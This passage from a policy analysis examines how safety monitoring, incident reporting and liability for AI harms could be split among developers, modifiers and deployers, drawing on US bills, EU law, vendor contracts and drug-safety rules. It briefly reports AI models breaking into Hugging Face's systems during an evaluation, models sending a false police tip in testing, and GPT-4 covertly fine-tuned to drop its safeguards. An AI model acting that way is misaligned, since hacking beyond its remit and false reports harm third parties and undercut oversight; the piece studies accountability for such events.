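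The liability rule closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, in which the victim had not chosen to use OpenAI's models and had no deployer to sue. The wrong dose is a harder case because, although the patient is a third party, the assistant only displayed a figure and a doctor decided to use it. A court might see the error as a faulty answer rather than an action by the model. The distinction would matter less if the assistant could order the drug itself.

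Two rival bills also concentrate on frontier developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to verify safety, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government test models directly. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft by Senate negotiators would have overridden them. That draft combined a duty of care for AI firms with a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

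Trahan has also drafted a liability bill, the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for European legislation to fill the gap left by the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive.

A bill from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, covers deployers in more detail. According to their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, developers would be liable for defective design and failure to warn, among other things. A deployer would be liable in the same way if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case, as long as the developer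 was a party and solvent.

If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could try to recover the money later. A hospital would then have good reason to avoid products whose maker it could not sue. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, so a developer could not use them to escape responsibility.

The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. In the dosing example, this could include both the software firm and the company that trained the model. The sponsors' summary has no rule for dividing liability between them. A law can therefore place the main burden on developers without specifying which developer should act.

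### The case for downstream parties

A wrong answer about blood thinners does no harm in a novel but may kill a hospital patient. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more generally that safety depends on the context in which a model is used. One of their examples is a phishing email. Its text may look like any business message, and the danger is in the link or attachment, which the model that wrote the text does not have access to. Retraining the model would not help much, but an email provider can scan the link.

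A small trial of AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight, shows that success on a developer's own premises can be a poor guide to what happens elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. Claude lost money in the first trial. Months later, results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

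The deployer also knows the people the system affects. A hospital has its patients' test results and can see what happens to them after treatment. It can restore a pharmacist's check on high-risk drugs without knowing anything about the model's weights, and the check would catch errors from every source, including the doctor.

Health, banking and employment regulators already oversee many deployers and have inspectors who understand the work. Schwab and colleagues found that most binding duties outside the United States and China already fall on parties that such regulators can reach. Governor Gavin Newsom of California used a related argument against rules for developers in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. He objected that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk environment. A year later he signed SB 53, which also regulates developers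 but imposes lighter duties on them.

Finally, a developer cannot foresee every use. In its model card for Llama 4, an open-weight model released in 2025, Meta states that its testing could not cover all scenarios and tells those who build on the model to test and tune it for safety in their own applications before deployment. This advice suits Meta, which would rather not answer for other companies' products, but Meta could hardly do the testing itself because it does not know what most of those companies are building.

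In bills and policy proposals, the deployer-first approach usually takes the form of protection for developers. The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress override certain state laws. Under the framework, states could not punish AI companies "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models" (quoted in Engadget's *The White House proposes new AI policy framework that supersedes state laws*). According to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, states also could not regulate AI development or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. This last limit would benefit deployers too, so the framework would reduce states' power to add duties for both developers and deployers.

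A draft federal statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball separates development from deployment more cleanly. It would replace state rules on how developers design, train, evaluate and release models with one national framework. It would preserve "State authority over uses and deployments", along with general laws on matters such as consumer protection and contracts.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers a conditional shield against lawsuits over professional uses of their systems. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* explains that a developer would have to publish its system instructions and known failure modes, and update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a flaw. It would lose the shield if it missed the deadline or acted recklessly. A doctor who misread an AI-generated treatment plan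 would remain liable. This arrangement makes most sense when a trained person reviews each answer and the developer has disclosed enough for that person to judge it, though disclosing a weakness such as kidney dosing will help only if someone at the hospital reads the document.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms if they did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also satisfy the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules. This protection would not by itself make deployers responsible. Unless another law did, victims would bear the loss, even though they are seldom the party that could have prevented it most cheaply.

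The US administration has since moved in practice towards rules that put the main burden on developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to new models. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

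### How each side answers the other

Supporters of developer-first rules can accept that harm depends on use without accepting that the developer must foresee every use. A manufacturer can learn from complaints after release. It can also spread the cost of rare accidents across all its customers through the price, which a single hospital cannot do. A deployer's knowledge of the setting is little help when the fault is in the model, and one hospital may see only one case of unexplained bleeding.

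The vending machine trial also supports this reply. In the first trial, Anthropic's employees had already talked Claude into steep discounts, so the developer had seen the weakness before the system reached the newspaper. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing information gaps between model developers, application providers and deployers. If so, customers will find it harder to judge from a few trials what an agent might do.

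A developer-first supporter can also point to cases in which no downstream party did anything wrong. The White House's wording about a third party's unlawful conduct assumes that someone broke the law by using a model. In the Hugging Face incident, the models broke into another company's systems without anyone using them to break the law. PBS notes that the framework does not address out-of-control agents, an omission that safety advocates criticised. The deployer-first approach has little to offer for this kind of harm.

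The best reply from supporters of deployer-first rules is that control over the weights is of little use to a developer that does not know anything has gone wrong. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI was running that evaluation itself. A developer is surely much less likely to notice one bad dose at a hospital, through another firm's product.

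They can also argue that heavy liability would make developers too cautious. A developer that had to pay for every medical error might forbid medical use in its terms or train the model to refuse questions about doses. That would prevent some bleeds and spare the developer from paying for them, but other patients would lose a tool that catches doctors' mistakes. Heavy liability could also be unfair, because downstream fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and the original developer might then have to pay for another firm's change. The Future of Life Institute's bill makes an exception for changes that the developer could not foresee, but this risk is now widely known in the industry, so the exception might not apply.

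Each side is right about some kinds of harm. The remaining dispute is largely about how often serious errors begin in shared model weights and how often they begin in a deploying firm's own data, instructions or working practices. The bills on both sides rest on assumptions about these frequencies rather than measurements.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both political parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users alike. This would remove the risk that shielding one of them leaves nobody responsible, but it would not define either one's safety duties. If one party has to pay for everything, however, the others may take less care.

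### Which duties suit each approach

The least-cost avoider may differ across the three duties. The deployer-first approach fits monitoring best, at least for harm to identifiable people. The hospital already has the patient's records, whereas the developer would need to obtain them from hospitals all over the world, which would raise privacy problems. Developers remain better placed to watch for some other dangers, such as dangerous behaviour in their own tests and misuse that shows up only across many customers' accounts on a hosted model.

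The first incident report should come from whoever saw the harm, which is usually the deployer. But a report that goes only to the hospital's own regulator may never reach anyone who can compare it with reports about other products. A developer-first law gives the regulator a few well-resourced companies to deal with, but those companies may not have heard about the harm.

The developer-first approach works best for fixing faults in the weights of a hosted model, because one correction can reach every product. It works much less well when the error comes from a firm's drug reference, or when the model runs on a hospital's own servers. The deployer is also responsible for stopping the immediate danger, because it can switch the assistant off immediately without waiting for anyone to find the cause.

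Compensation is a separate matter, because a company can pay for harm that it could neither see nor repair. The Future of Life Institute argues that no single victim, deployer or downstream provider could absorb or insure against a catastrophe. That is a good reason to make a large developer pay for one, even if someone else was better placed to foresee it. It is a weaker reason to make the developer pay for one patient's bleed, which a hospital's ordinary insurance may well cover.

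## Two views that divide the burden: by statute or by contract

A law could divide safety duties between developers and deployers according to what each controls and knows, and require them to share safety information with one another. Some people would rather let the companies divide the duties by contract and let courts decide who pays for harm. The EU's AI Act already divides some duties by statute. In most other places, no law specific to AI applies, so contracts determine the division by default.

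### How modifiers add risk

The most detailed work on dividing duties by statute concerns firms that modify another developer's model. Williams and colleagues assume that governments will regulate the developers of powerful models, and ask whether this is enough when thousands of other firms can change those models afterwards.

A modifier can weaken a model's safety training, sometimes without the developer noticing. In one demonstration that Williams and colleagues cite, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own online service until it acted on harmful instructions. A modifier can also make a model more capable. Another team measured this as a "compute-equivalent gain", the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques it studied gave a gain of more than fivefold, and many gave more than twentyfold. So if a model took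 10²⁵ operations to train, a fine-tuning job of 10²³ operations might make it perform some tasks as well as a model that took 5 × 10²⁵. Such a job would fall below the EU's compute threshold for modifiers, however large the gain.

A deployer with access to a model's weights can change the model more deeply, but can also check those changes more easily. A firm that fine-tunes a hosted model may be unable to examine the result closely enough to see that fine-tuning has removed a safeguard.

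Williams and colleagues call verifiable examples of actual harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because harms are hard to trace to a modification and journalists rarely investigate whether anyone had modified the model. Their main example is that modified versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion have made it easier to create realistic fake pictures of celebrities, but they do not know whether modified models produced the particular fakes that made the news. When they published in 2025, the case for regulating modifiers therefore rested mainly on laboratory demonstrations.

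### Regulating modifiers directly or through the developer

A government could place duties directly on modifiers. Williams and colleagues list candidates such as registering with an authority, updating the developer's documentation, testing the modified model, and restoring any safeguards the modification removed. A modifier might also have to report safety incidents to the model developer, which would be the first half of a relay duty. Direct regulation lets the authority act against the firm that made the dangerous change without waiting for the developer to do so.

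The disadvantages come mostly from the number of companies the law would cover. A start-up might leave the market because it can't afford to comply, or ignore the law because it doesn't expect an inspection. Regulators might also lack enough people who can write or assess a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A company that accidentally disables a safeguard while modifying a model also won't know that it has anything to report.

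The alternative is to make the developer manage the risk of modification. It might have to test how fine-tuning could make its model more dangerous and leave a safety margin for this. It might also have to vet customers, limit how much they may fine-tune, and cut off anyone who trains the model on data about chemical or biological weapons. Several developers already do some of this voluntarily. But if they were responsible for every modification, they might forbid useful ones or store customers' conversations for long periods to check them. A developer could also try to evade a ban on certain training data by moving the work to a subsidiary. Many of these measures would be impractical for open-weight models.

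Direct regulation needs a rule for choosing which modifiers to cover. Williams and colleagues suggest criteria based on:

- the size of the modifier
- the compute that the modification used
- the compute that the original model used
- whether the developer permits significant modifications
- whether the developer's safety case still holds for the modified version

A good criterion would track risk closely, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many firms. None of the five meets all these conditions. A regulator can easily count a firm's employees, but a small firm can remove a safeguard as thoroughly as a large one. Checking whether the safety case still holds tracks risk much more closely, but it requires expert judgement.

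### What Williams and colleagues recommend

Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance. Under it, modifiers would build only on models whose developers accept incident reports, and would report incidents promptly. Developers would keep clear records of model versions and warn a modifier whose changes seemed to have increased risk. Once governments regulate developers, they should require them to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments and guard against the dangerous ones where feasible. Binding duties for modifiers would come later, if modified models still caused enough harm to justify them.

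The paper sketches a test for which modifiers those later duties should cover. They would apply only to a firm that modified an already regulated model, and only if it knowingly altered the safeguards significantly or had other reasons to believe that its change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the developer or a large improvement at tasks used in high-risk fields. The firm would have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it.

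This test suits dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks better than dosing errors. The software firm in the dosing example did not knowingly weaken any safeguard. Its training examples included too few patients with kidney disease, and it may never have thought about the effect. Because the test depends on what a firm has reason to believe, it could also discourage firms from investigating. The proposal does not cover the hospital group, because the paper deals only with organisations that change a model.

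In the short term, the recommendations are also closer to the developer-first approach than to a real division of duties, since only developers would have binding ones. But the paper gives modifiers a defined role and explains what evidence would justify making that role compulsory.

### The Partnership on AI's division by role

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, has divided the work among more parties. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) originally addressed model developers. After public comments, the organisation added those who modify models, provide applications or host models. The version for open-weight models names one or more primary actors for each safety measure, and sometimes a secondary actor that should support or adapt the measure. The table lists the measures that apply after release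 and those for a particular use.

| Measure | Primary actors | Secondary actors |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a particular use | Modifiers, application providers | None |
| Monitoring of misuse, unintended use and user feedback | Model developers, application providers | Modifiers |
| Channels for reporting incidents | Model developers, hosting services, application providers | Modifiers, hosting services |
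| Penalties for users who break the rules | Hosting services, application providers | None |
| Policies for incident response and for withdrawing a model | Model developers, hosting services | Modifiers |

Each party's duties broadly depend on what it can control. A hosting service that runs a model for its customers should monitor how they use it. A service that only offers the weights for download cannot do this, so it should act on reports of abuse.

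The guidance assigns no measures to hospitals and banks. It classes organisations that use AI products as "users", along with individual chatbot users and medical patients. In the dosing example, the software firm would have to monitor the assistant and give the hospital group a way to report the bleed, but nobody at the hospital group would have to use it. The guidance encourages all parties to share information about problems, but it does not specify what anyone should send or by when.

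### Whether anyone performs a shared duty

Three kinds of company share primary responsibility for incident channels under the Partnership's guidance, and hosting services appear in both columns. Each kind of company might leave the work to the others, which is the main objection to dividing duties.

Game theorists call this problem the volunteer's dilemma, after a 1985 paper by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann. Suppose that *n* companies would each gain *b* if at least one of them reported a fault, and that reporting costs a company *c*, which is less than *b*. A company that reports gets *b* − *c* for certain, while one that stays silent gets *b* unless all the others stay silent too. In the equilibrium where every company is equally likely to report, the two choices have the same expected payoff, so the probability that all the others stay silent is *c*/*b*. The probability that nobody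 reports is then (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1), which increases with the number of companies. If *c* is half of *b*, it is 25% for two companies and about 35% for three, and it approaches 50% as more join.

In the model, one report is as good as several, and a company that stays silent loses only its share of the benefit. A statute can change both conditions by giving each company a different task and a separate penalty for neglecting it. The hospital group knows that the patient bled and the software firm has the record of the suggested dose, so neither company's report could replace the other's. Under the AI Act, the hospital group will have to inform the software firm regardless of what the firm tells the authority. The objection is therefore much stronger against voluntary guidance with overlapping roles than against a law that gives one party one task and one deadline.

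Even a precise law leaves companies some room to delay acting. A company may say that it did not know enough to have to report, or dispute whether it counts as a modifier. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in AI supply chains. Drug companies have divided safety duties in written agreements for decades, so their experience is better evidence than a theoretical model with invented numbers.

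### What model developers' terms require

The case for contracts is that companies know their own products better than a legislature does. A hospital group with excellent pharmacists could agree to do more of the checking in return for a lower price. The parties could also revise a contract in weeks, whereas amending a statute may take years. Williams and colleagues point out that the general duty to take reasonable care, which courts apply, can cover dangers no legislator foresaw and imposes liability only when harm has occurred.

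The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms for business customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* is undated, and a newer services agreement seems to have replaced OpenAI's *Business Terms*.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI, older terms |
|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs | The customer, with human review where appropriate | The customer, with human review where appropriate |
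| What the customer must report | A compromised account, or an attack that may affect the service | Unauthorised access to its account or the service |
| Main grounds for suspension | Risk to the service, breach of the rules, legal obstacles, a material rise in costs | Legal requirements, a credible risk of harm to anyone, repeated or material breach of policies |
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
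| Claims the customer covers | Claims related to its data, or to use that breaks certain rules | Claims related to its application or its data, or to use that breaks the terms |
| Cap on liability | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments for the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

Both sets of terms leave monitoring to the customer. The customer must notify the developer about problems with the security of the service, but not about injuries to the people the customer serves. The software firm would have to tell Anthropic if someone stole its password, but not if its dosing assistant had caused a patient to bleed. Neither developer promises to warn customers when it finds that a model they use gives dangerous answers. In its older terms, OpenAI expressly declines to guarantee "that defects will be corrected."

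Confidentiality clauses may also slow information sharing. Both developers treat a customer's questions and the model's answers as that customer's confidential information. A developer that found the wrong dose in one firm's records probably could not show the exchange to other firms without permission, though it could presumably describe the fault in general terms.

A developer can stop some harm quickly by suspending a customer's access. OpenAI's older terms allow this when there is a credible risk of harm to a third party, which would cover a patient. Anthropic lists illegal use and breaches of its usage policy among its grounds, without mentioning harm to third parties. Anthropic will try to give notice but accepts no liability for the consequences, so a hospital that relied on the assistant would need another way to check doses.

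Other terms put much of the responsibility for medical use on the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. They also require users of ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for medical organisations, to verify its information and exercise their own professional judgement. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review certain high-risk advice, including medical advice, but only when it went directly to consumers, so the requirement would not have covered an assistant for hospital doctors.

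The November terms also cover Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, which can send messages and make purchases. The user is responsible for what the agents do. The user must also supervise them in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, which is demanding for someone who bought an agent so they could pay less attention.

### Who pays under these contracts

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages. Under both sets of terms, the developer indemnifies the customer mainly against claims that the service or its output infringes somebody's intellectual property. OpenAI does not cover claims about output if, for example, the customer switched off a relevant safety feature or combined the output with another company's product. Neither developer promises to cover claims for bodily injury.

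Suppose, with invented figures, that the software firm pays €200,000 a year for a hosted model and a court orders it to pay the injured patient €1.5 million. Even if the fault began in the model, the cap would limit the firm's claim against the developer to €200,000. The firm might recover nothing, because both sets of terms also exclude indirect and consequential losses. An August 2026 copy of OpenAI's business terms still contained this exclusion, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a ConductAtlas page that tracks changes to the contract.

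If the patient sued the developer instead, the firm might still have to pay. Under OpenAI's older terms, the customer must cover third-party claims related to its own application, and the cap does not limit that obligation. Anthropic's equivalent is narrower, but it includes claims related to the customer's inputs. A lawyer could argue that this covers a wrong answer to a doctor's question, since the question was an input. Meta's licence for its open-weight model Llama 4 also requires whoever uses the model to cover third-party claims that result from that use.

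Defenders of contracts can reply that the customer agreed to these terms, that the liability caps protect both sides, and that a dissatisfied customer can leave. But a small firm has little chance to negotiate. Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice, while any other amendment needs both parties' signatures. Courts often interpret an unclear term against the company that wrote it, but under another clause neither party counts as the drafter, so the customer loses that argument. A large hospital group or cloud company may well get a better deal. A firm with ten employees could try another developer, but both of these companies offer much the same terms.

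The law can improve the weaker party's position without setting every term of the contract. For example, Article 25 of the AI Act will require agreements for high-risk products. Williams and colleagues suggest that even voluntary government guidance could help modifiers press developers for information about risks.

### Product liability in the EU

The patient signed none of these contracts. In the EU, her claim would depend largely on the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It treats software as a product, including software used over a network, so it can cover both the assistant and a hosted model.

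The software firm is the manufacturer of the assistant, and the model is a component. If the model is defective and makes the assistant defective, the model developer is liable along with the firm, and the patient can claim the full amount from either. The fact that a doctor accepted the wrong figure does not reduce what either must pay. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the assistant's design or from the firm's instructions to the developer. If the firm had connected a sound model to an outdated drug reference, the patient's claim would be against the firm.

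A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. Product-safety law may define which modifications are substantial. If it does not, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

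A modifier is not liable for a defect in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This defence makes sense for a machine with separate parts but is difficult to apply to a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can alter weights throughout the model and no one can identify the part that holds the dosing error.

The meaning of "control" may cause further disputes. A manufacturer's control includes changes it authorises, so a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service could remain liable for the versions its customers train. It is less clear whether a licence that lets anyone modify downloaded weights has the same effect. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist would qualify, but a large company that releases weights to attract business might not.

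The directive also makes it easier to prove what caused an injury. Once a claimant has shown that her case is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. These rules would help the patient obtain the developer's test results, but only if she knew that software had suggested the dose. The companies could still argue that she might have bled at the correct dose.

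Companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person, but depending on national law, they may still be able to use one to limit what they owe each other. The software firm could therefore pay the patient in full and recover only a year's fees from the developer.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, mainly for injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. Hugging Face could not use it to recover its losses from the July break-in, and a job applicant could not use it to claim for discrimination alone. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with some claims of this kind, which require proof that a company was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault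 had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

Claims outside product liability therefore still depend on each country's law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in how the public and businesses are protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm.

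### Lawsuits as US policy

The US administration argued for liability most openly in autumn 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That month he also refused to give AI companies a federal "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident and that the companies could slow down whenever they wanted.

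The White House's March 2026 framework had a different emphasis, since it would have stopped states from punishing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The two positions are compatible if developers are responsible for what their models do unprompted and users are responsible for deliberate misuse, but a dosing error fits neither category. Bessent's word "creators" does not settle who is responsible for such an error, because both the model developer and the software firm helped create the assistant.

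Existing law does not settle how to divide the burden either. Eastland (2026) found few precedents on who must pay for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be, in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. The main US law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted by Stanciuc).

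Two proposals in Congress would fill part of this gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further and would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A victim would then not need to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is hard for outsiders to know.

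Courts act only after someone has suffered harm. The threat of a lawsuit makes a company more careful only if the company expects to lose when it is careless, and it has little basis for expecting that while precedents are so rare. The standard contracts may help to keep precedents rare, because both Anthropic and, in its older terms, OpenAI send most disputes with business customers to private arbitration. If the software firm and the developer argued over who had caused the dosing error, the arbitrator's decision would not bind courts in later cases, and other firms might never hear of it. The patient could still sue in open court, but other hospitals might go on using the assistant for years before a judgment.

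The administration has not relied on lawsuits alone. On 9 October its AI task force, the SI Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", as Eastland reports. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The task force threatened unspecified consequences for delay. It later demanded external safety auditors, which is closer to regulation than to liability.

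The task force also appears to recognise that fear of liability can discourage reporting. It has since urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent. Such a limit could spare a company a fine but would not stop an injured patient from using the report in a lawsuit.

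## How drug safety law assigns the same duties

A medicine can pass through as many companies as an AI product. One firm may make the active substance, another may make the tablets, and a third may sell them abroad before a pharmacy gives them to a patient. Drug law makes one of these companies responsible for safety after release, and uses rules and mandatory contracts to get it information from the others. Detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines already on sale is called pharmacovigilance.

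The main EU rules are in *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), which still applied in December 2026. Its replacement, Directive (EU) 2026/2649, had just appeared in the Official Journal. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the new directive enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of its provisions apply only from December 2028.

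### The marketing authorisation holder

Selling a medicine in the EU requires a licence, with narrow exceptions. The company that holds the licence is called the marketing authorisation holder, whether or not it invented the drug or owns the factory. Before it gets the licence, an applicant must show that it has a person in charge of safety monitoring, according to amendments reproduced by EU Monitor, a site that tracks EU legislation. The regulator therefore knows before the first sale which company is responsible.

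Article 104 requires the holder to run a monitoring system equivalent to the one that each member state must run. The holder must evaluate all safety information scientifically, look for ways to reduce risks, and act on what it finds. It must also:

- keep a master file that describes the system, and show it to regulators on request
- run a risk management system for each medicine, although many licences from before July 2012 are exempt unless a regulator decides otherwise
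- check whether its measures to reduce risk are working
- audit the whole system regularly, and keep a note of the main findings in the master file until it has corrected the problems

Module I of the EU's detailed guidance, the Good Pharmacovigilance Practices, also requires marketing authorisation holders to update the product information as scientific knowledge develops and to tell doctors and patients about relevant risks. Romania's medicines agency (NAMMD) adopted the module in *Decision No. 15* (2013). One company must therefore monitor the drug, report problems and, to a large extent, fix them.

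The qualified person for pharmacovigilance is in charge of safety monitoring, and Article 104 requires the holder to have one "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. This person must live and work in the EU and sets up and maintains the monitoring system, and regulators know their name. Under Module I, regulators must be able to reach this person at any hour, and the holder must give them enough authority to influence the system. US law has no equivalent post.

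The holder may hire other firms to do the work. MHRA (2018), the UK medicines regulator, describes arrangements that range from occasional advice to outsourcing every critical safety process, and warns that contracts do not always let the holder manage the work properly. Regardless of the contract, ultimate responsibility "always remains with the marketing authorisation holder" (Module I, quoted in MHRA's *Responsibilities of MAHs participating in work sharing initiatives*, 2017). That notice concerns companies that jointly produce safety leaflets or training for doctors. Each company must still be able to show inspectors the approved materials and proof that doctors received them.

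The EU has tightened the rules on outsourcing, and the changes have applied in full since February 2026 (UGGC Avocats, *European regulation what does implementing regulation EU 2025/1466 mean for pharmaceutical companies*).

### Time limits and day zero

The holder must record every suspected adverse reaction it learns of, from anywhere in the world, including those reported by patients or by email. It then sends each report to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions. Serious reactions include those that kill the patient, threaten life, lead to a hospital stay or cause lasting disability.

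In the United States, the holder's equivalent is the "applicant", the company with approval to sell the drug. The table compares the time limits for reactions that occur domestically.

| Suspected reaction | EU holder | US applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, not on the drug's label | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious, already on the label | 15 days | Next periodic report |
| Not serious | 90 days | Next periodic report |

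US periodic reports are due every three months for the first three years after approval and then once a year. The EU's 15-day limit also covers all serious reactions abroad, while the US limit covers only those that are both serious and missing from the label.

A company does not have to establish that its drug caused the reaction before the time limit starts. Under EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI* (2014), a report that a doctor or patient volunteers counts as a suspected reaction even if it does not mention a cause, unless the sender specifically rules the drug out. The edition that replaced it keeps the same principle. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an application provider must first establish at least a probable link. The drug rule produces many reports of illnesses that the drug did not cause, but no single company has to recognise a pattern before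 the regulator sees the cases.

The time limit starts on day zero. Under Module VI, this is the day when anyone working for the holder, including a sales representative or contractor, first has four pieces of information: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. If any of these is missing, the holder must try to obtain it. Weekends and public holidays count towards the limit.

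Suppose the holder pays an outside call centre to answer its telephone enquiries. A nurse calls on 1 June to report a patient's liver failure, and the call centre forwards the details on 11 June. Day zero is 1 June, so the fifteen-day deadline is 16 June, five days after the holder receives the details. If the call centre had waited until 20 June, the deadline would have passed before the holder learned of the case.

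This rule gives the holder a strong reason to train its contractors and give them short deadlines. Module I extends safety training to staff whose main work isn't safety, such as those in sales, legal affairs and product complaints, because any of them might hear about a reaction first.

A revised international guideline on these reports took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, according to *Implementation strategy ICH E2D(R1)* from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Companies had until September to adapt. The guideline clarifies how to handle reports from social media, market research and patient support programmes, according to RegIntelHub's *ICH E2D(R1) Goes Live in EU*. EMA plans to revise Module VI to match.

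### The five-day option in the United States

The US rule for approved drugs, 21 CFR 314.80 (current text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations), contains a clear example of a relay duty. The applicant must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days, and so must any other company named on the label as a manufacturer, packer or distributor.

These other companies can report either to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, or to the applicant. A company that chooses the applicant must forward every serious case within five calendar days of first receiving it, including cases that the label already covers. The applicant must then investigate and report to the FDA as the rule requires. The company does not have to judge whether the reaction is unexpected, which the applicant is usually better placed to do because it has the other reports.

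The partner must also keep a record of what it sent and when, so an inspector can find out which company caused a delay. As the rule is worded, the applicant's 15 days start when the applicant itself receives the information, so a case can take 20 days to reach the FDA through the partner. In the EU, a contractor's delay counts against the holder's 15 days.

Similar options exist for other products. Under the eCFR, packers and distributors of prescription drugs sold without an approved application, which include some very old medicines, can report to the manufacturer instead of the FDA. *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)* shows that the rule for biological products, such as vaccines, covers companies that each carry out part of the manufacturing.

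After first reporting a serious, unexpected case, the applicant must promptly investigate it and send any new information within 15 days of receiving it. If it cannot get more information, it should keep a record of its attempts. Under the rule, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, which removes one reason not to report.

### Safety data exchange agreements

Many companies that share a drug are partners rather than contractors. For instance, one may own the licence in Europe, another may own it in Japan, and a third may promote the drug in several countries. They divide the safety work in a safety data exchange agreement, also called a pharmacovigilance agreement. Revipharm's *Safety Data Exchange Agreements (SDEAs)* (2015) restates the EU guidance that such contracts should be detailed, up to date and clear about each party's responsibilities.

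A typical agreement settles the following points:

- the medicines and countries it covers, and the definitions that both companies will use
- which company keeps the main safety database
- how many days each company has to send a case to the other, and in what format
- which company reports to each regulator
- which company questions the doctor further, searches medical journals and answers medical enquiries
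- which company looks for patterns across cases and proposes changes to the label
- how each company can check the other's work, and what happens to the data when the partnership ends

The companies also usually compare their lists of cases at regular intervals, which is called reconciliation. If a distributor's list shows that it sent 40 cases in March and the holder's shows that it received 38, they can look for the missing two. Without this check, the holder couldn't tell a lost email from a month with fewer reactions.

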